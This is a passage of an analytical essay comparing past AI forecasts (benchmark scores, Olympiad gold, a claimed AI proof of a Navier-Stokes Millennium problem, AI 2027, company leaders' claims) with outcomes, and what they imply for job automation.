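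The speed of adoption so far can't decide between the two views, because no current AI can do everything a remote employee does, as Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work suggest. Slow adoption of today's systems is what both Narayanan and Kapoor and Aschenbrenner would predict. More useful evidence would come from fields where AI is already strong, and from how the delays change as it improves:

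| What to measure | If diffusion takes decades | If AI can work like a remote employee |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in software releases compared with growth in commits | Releases stay far behind | Releases catch up as models improve |
| Gains in old code and established companies | Stay well below gains in new ones | Come close within a year or two |
| Human time spent checking each piece of AI work | Falls slowly | Falls quickly, with no rise in serious faults |
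| Output per worker at companies that adopt early | Pulls ahead gradually | Pulls ahead sharply, without a long reorganization |

Some of the data needed for the first row already exist. In the GitHub study, autocomplete tools, which suggest code as a programmer types, raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%. Agents that work alongside the programmer then raised commits by roughly another 75% and releases by another 20%. Releases grew a little over a quarter as much as commits in both cases, so the much more capable agents did almost nothing to close the gap. That favors Narayanan and Kapoor, but the data cover only two generations of tools, and neither could do much of the reviewing, testing and planning that comes between writing code and releasing it.

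## How forecasts made since 2016 have turned out

It is too early to judge a forecast that AI will be able to do most jobs by 2050. But since 2016 forecasters have also predicted many smaller things, such as AI's score on a particular test by a particular date, and enough of those dates have passed to judge how accurate these predictions were.

The 2016 AI Impacts survey also asked researchers about 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with what AI could do in 2023 and found them "just right" overall. AI was writing high-school essays by 2022, about four years before the researchers' median date. But it still couldn't fold laundry or beat the best human players at Angry Birds, both of which the researchers had expected by then. By contrast, when forecasts of AI's test scores made since that survey have missed, they have usually been too low.

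### Test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, published the results of a forecasting contest he had commissioned. One question was about MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters' combined prediction was 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt thought the second figure surprisingly high. At the end of June 2022 Google announced a model that scored 50.3%, close to the forecast for June 2025.

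The Forecasting Research Institute held its own tournament in 2022. Over four months, 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about AI and other possible threats to humanity, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. One question asked when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would do so by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute later calculated that, across the tournament's four questions about AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

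A year-ahead survey did much better. Around the end of 2024, its respondents predicted several AI benchmark scores for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their predictions with the results. The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems. It was too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, and on Cybench, which tests hacking skills. FrontierMath was somewhat easier to forecast because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% at about the time of the survey.

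The institute's standing panel started in mid-2025. One member was Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. His *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the panel's forecasts and his own with what happened. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists expected.

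| Forecast | Question | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, August 2021 | MATH score by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% in June 2022 |
| Tournament, 2022 | Year of Olympiad gold standard | 2035 (superforecasters), 2030 (experts) | July 2025 |
| Survey, around the end of 2024 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Same survey | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Same survey | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
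| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Year AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 | Claimed in September 2026 |
| Panel, 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Mostly below 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Panel, 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Mostly below 23% | 53% by the end of 2025, possibly on different problems |
| Panel, April and May 2026 | Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |

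The programming result is doubtful. When Zheng and colleagues introduced LiveCodeBench Pro in June 2025, the best model solved 53% of the medium-difficulty problems and none of the hard ones. The panel's forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was probably for a harder set, since nobody would have predicted a score so far below what models had already reached on the medium problems. Todd's outcome of 53% matches that old medium score, and he doesn't say which problems it covers. The match may be a coincidence, but the row shouldn't count as a miss until someone confirms that the forecast and the outcome refer to the same problems.

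Some of the errors came from how people extrapolated scores. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. That rule works only for low scores, since a score of 60% can't double. Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, work for all scores. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to 40.7% in about a year, which multiplied the odds by 34. Adding the same number of percentage points each month would have given a forecast of about 70% for September 2026, while assuming the odds kept growing at the same rate would have given about 90%, much closer to the actual 94%.

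### The mathematics surprise

The largest miss in the table is in mathematics. The survey question gives the Millennium Prize Problems as examples of what AI would have to solve. According to Todd, the researchers' median answer was about 2054. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI proved that the speed can grow without limit when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), about ten thousand AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours, and most people mean the version of the problem without such a force. The official problem statement accepts a breakdown with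 or without the force, so the proof counts, although it solves an easier version than many mathematicians had hoped for.

OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. By 17 September someone outside the company had rebuilt the code, rerun it and audited its assumptions, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026).

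The written proof is less certain because it differs from the Lean version, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. At one step, for example, the written proof is meant to control a function using four extra derivatives, while the Lean code needs five. The Lean check therefore can't confirm the written argument, which could contain errors even though the theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the code proves the theorem and don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

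The theorem is very probably correct, but nobody has formally validated it, and mathematicians are still working through the argument. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, Lei and Ren (2026) take more than a hundred pages to make half of it readable, and they claim no mathematical contribution of their own. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each Millennium problem, won't consider a solution until it has been in a qualifying publication for two years and mathematicians generally accept it, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*. That can't happen before the autumn of 2028, and OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize.

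It is also debatable whether AI solved the problem unaided. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the proof as the work of mathematicians and AI models together. The day before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge published similar results for two related sets of equations, after about a year of working with AI agents.

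Even with these reservations, 2054 looks far too late. OpenAI has since claimed to have solved part of a second Millennium problem, which concerns the equations behind particle physics. On 10 November a committee of five outside physicists accepted that part, though they said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

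The forecast of 2054 was also hard to reconcile with the researchers' forecast of 2042 for HLMI in the same survey, because HLMI includes solving open mathematics problems. Since the 2023 survey, they had moved the date for solving such a problem about four years later and the date for HLMI five years earlier. Many of them had probably never thought about the two questions together.

People who gave probabilities for the near future did less badly. In 2025 the institute's panel gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. Events with a 10% chance do happen, so this one result doesn't show that the panel judged badly.

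### Todd's ranking of the forecasters

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the last 18 months of progress most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. He thinks company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

One author selected these forecasts, and he had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so fast progress supports his earlier position. He is open about his own mistakes, though. He scores five of his formal forecasts and finds that three fell within his stated ranges, while two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, predicted much slower progress than occurred. The LiveCodeBench Pro miss is doubtful.

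His claim that "almost everyone" was too slow is an overstatement. The median respondent in the survey that Epoch AI checked expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025. Todd, forecasting more than half a year later, expected only 32% by the end of 2026. People who follow AI benchmarks closely seem to have predicted them fairly well a year ahead, and the large errors come mostly from other groups or from longer-range forecasts.

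The superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts have. In 2025 and 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose from 7.5 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, but barely changed for the public.

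### AI 2027 and the company leaders

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario gave figures for almost every few-month period, so it is unusually easy to check. It predicted that AI agents would score 85% on a standard test of software repairs by mid-2025, but the best models scored about 75%. In early 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By August the group's estimate had risen to 70% to 90%.

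The scenario had AI overtaking the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 35 months, until about March 2028. At 70% to 90%, it would happen between May and the end of 2027. These dates assume that real progress stays at the same percentage of the scenario's pace, but the scenario speeds up once AI starts doing the research. The group also graded its own work, although outsiders can check most of the numbers.

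*AI 2027* underestimated revenue, forecasting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that point.

Company leaders' most quotable claims have done worse than Todd's rule of thumb suggests. In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. That October he said the 90% figure was true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with, a much narrower claim. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disputed even the figure for Anthropic. Google, which employs far more programmers, put its share at about half in early 2026.

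Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. At that point, the best AI agent could complete only a few percent of ordinary freelance projects. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. Schmidt made that forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Three months earlier, Schmidt had wrongly predicted that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year.

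Schmidt's two predictions fit a wider pattern, in which predictions about difficult tests have been more accurate than predictions about what happens at work, the best known of which is Hinton's about radiologists. Amodei's most important claim about jobs is still unresolved. In May 2025 he said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, a period that ends in May 2030.

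### Growth and employment

Forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on the wider economy by now have been right. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and he reports that most forecasters agreed. The strongest candidate for an exception is the gap in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, but researchers still dispute its cause.

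AI use and revenue have nevertheless grown faster than forecasters expected. Most of the panel thought AI would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

These figures are compatible with a nearly unchanged economy because they are still small. Revenue of $100 billion is about 0.3% of US economic output, and some of it comes from other countries. If AI assists with 5.7% of work and saves a quarter of the time on it, it saves about 1.4% of all working hours. Forecasters could have underestimated both figures by half and still been right about employment.

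The correct forecast of little change is also weak evidence that automation will take decades. Even in *AI 2027*, where AI takes over the world's economy within a few years, it has taken only some jobs by late 2026, mainly from junior programmers. If the fastest and slowest forecasts both predict little change in 2026, seeing little change that year gives no reason to prefer either.

### What early results imply for jobs

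Suppose a forecaster in 2021 expected AI to take five years to master hard mathematics and another 15 to become able to do most jobs, and expected employers to take ten more to adopt it. She would have predicted that AI would be doing most jobs in 2051. Then AI masters hard mathematics in one year. If only mathematics is moving faster than she expected, her date moves to 2047. If all AI progress is five times as fast as she expected, the second stage takes three years and her date moves to 2035, even if adoption still takes ten years.

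The evidence so far favors a position between these two, closer to the first for many occupations. In 2023 researchers expected AI to be able to wire a new house ten years before it solved a famous mathematics problem. AI seems to have solved the mathematics problem first, and electricians still wire new houses. So AI's success at the task researchers thought hardest doesn't mean it can do the tasks they thought were easier.

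The biggest surprises have also come on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as competition problems and Lean proofs, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. A result in mathematics that comes earlier than forecast is a good reason to expect faster automation of programming and other work with clear right answers, but a much weaker reason to expect earlier automation of social work or site management.

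Forecasting questions have a similar bias, because someone has to be able to determine the answers. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of a prize tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting site. It found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. A scorecard made up mainly of benchmarks would have missed the overestimates.

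Scoring forecasts before their dates arrive adds another bias. Suppose forecasters give each of 100 unrelated milestones a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by 2035, and these probabilities are well judged. About ten milestones will have happened by the end of 2026. A list of AI's achievements at that point will include ten milestones whose median dates were too late and none whose median dates were too early, even though the forecasters made no mistake. The same bias may affect the Olympiad and Millennium results. It may also affect the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026, since AI could exceed them before then but can't be shown to have fallen short until that date.

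A question about the score on a fixed date avoids this problem, because the forecast can be checked on that date whether progress is fast or slow. The MATH contest and the survey for 2025 both used such questions. Of the four fixed-date forecasts in the table, one was right and three were too low, so forecasters probably do tend to underestimate test scores. But four is a small sample, and the three forecasts from 2025 all depend on the same generation of models.

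Very few long-range forecasts of job-automating AI can be scored yet. In the 2016 survey, the forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, and HLMI did not arrive. That result does little to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones, since even someone who had put the chance at 30% thought HLMI was more likely not to arrive by then.
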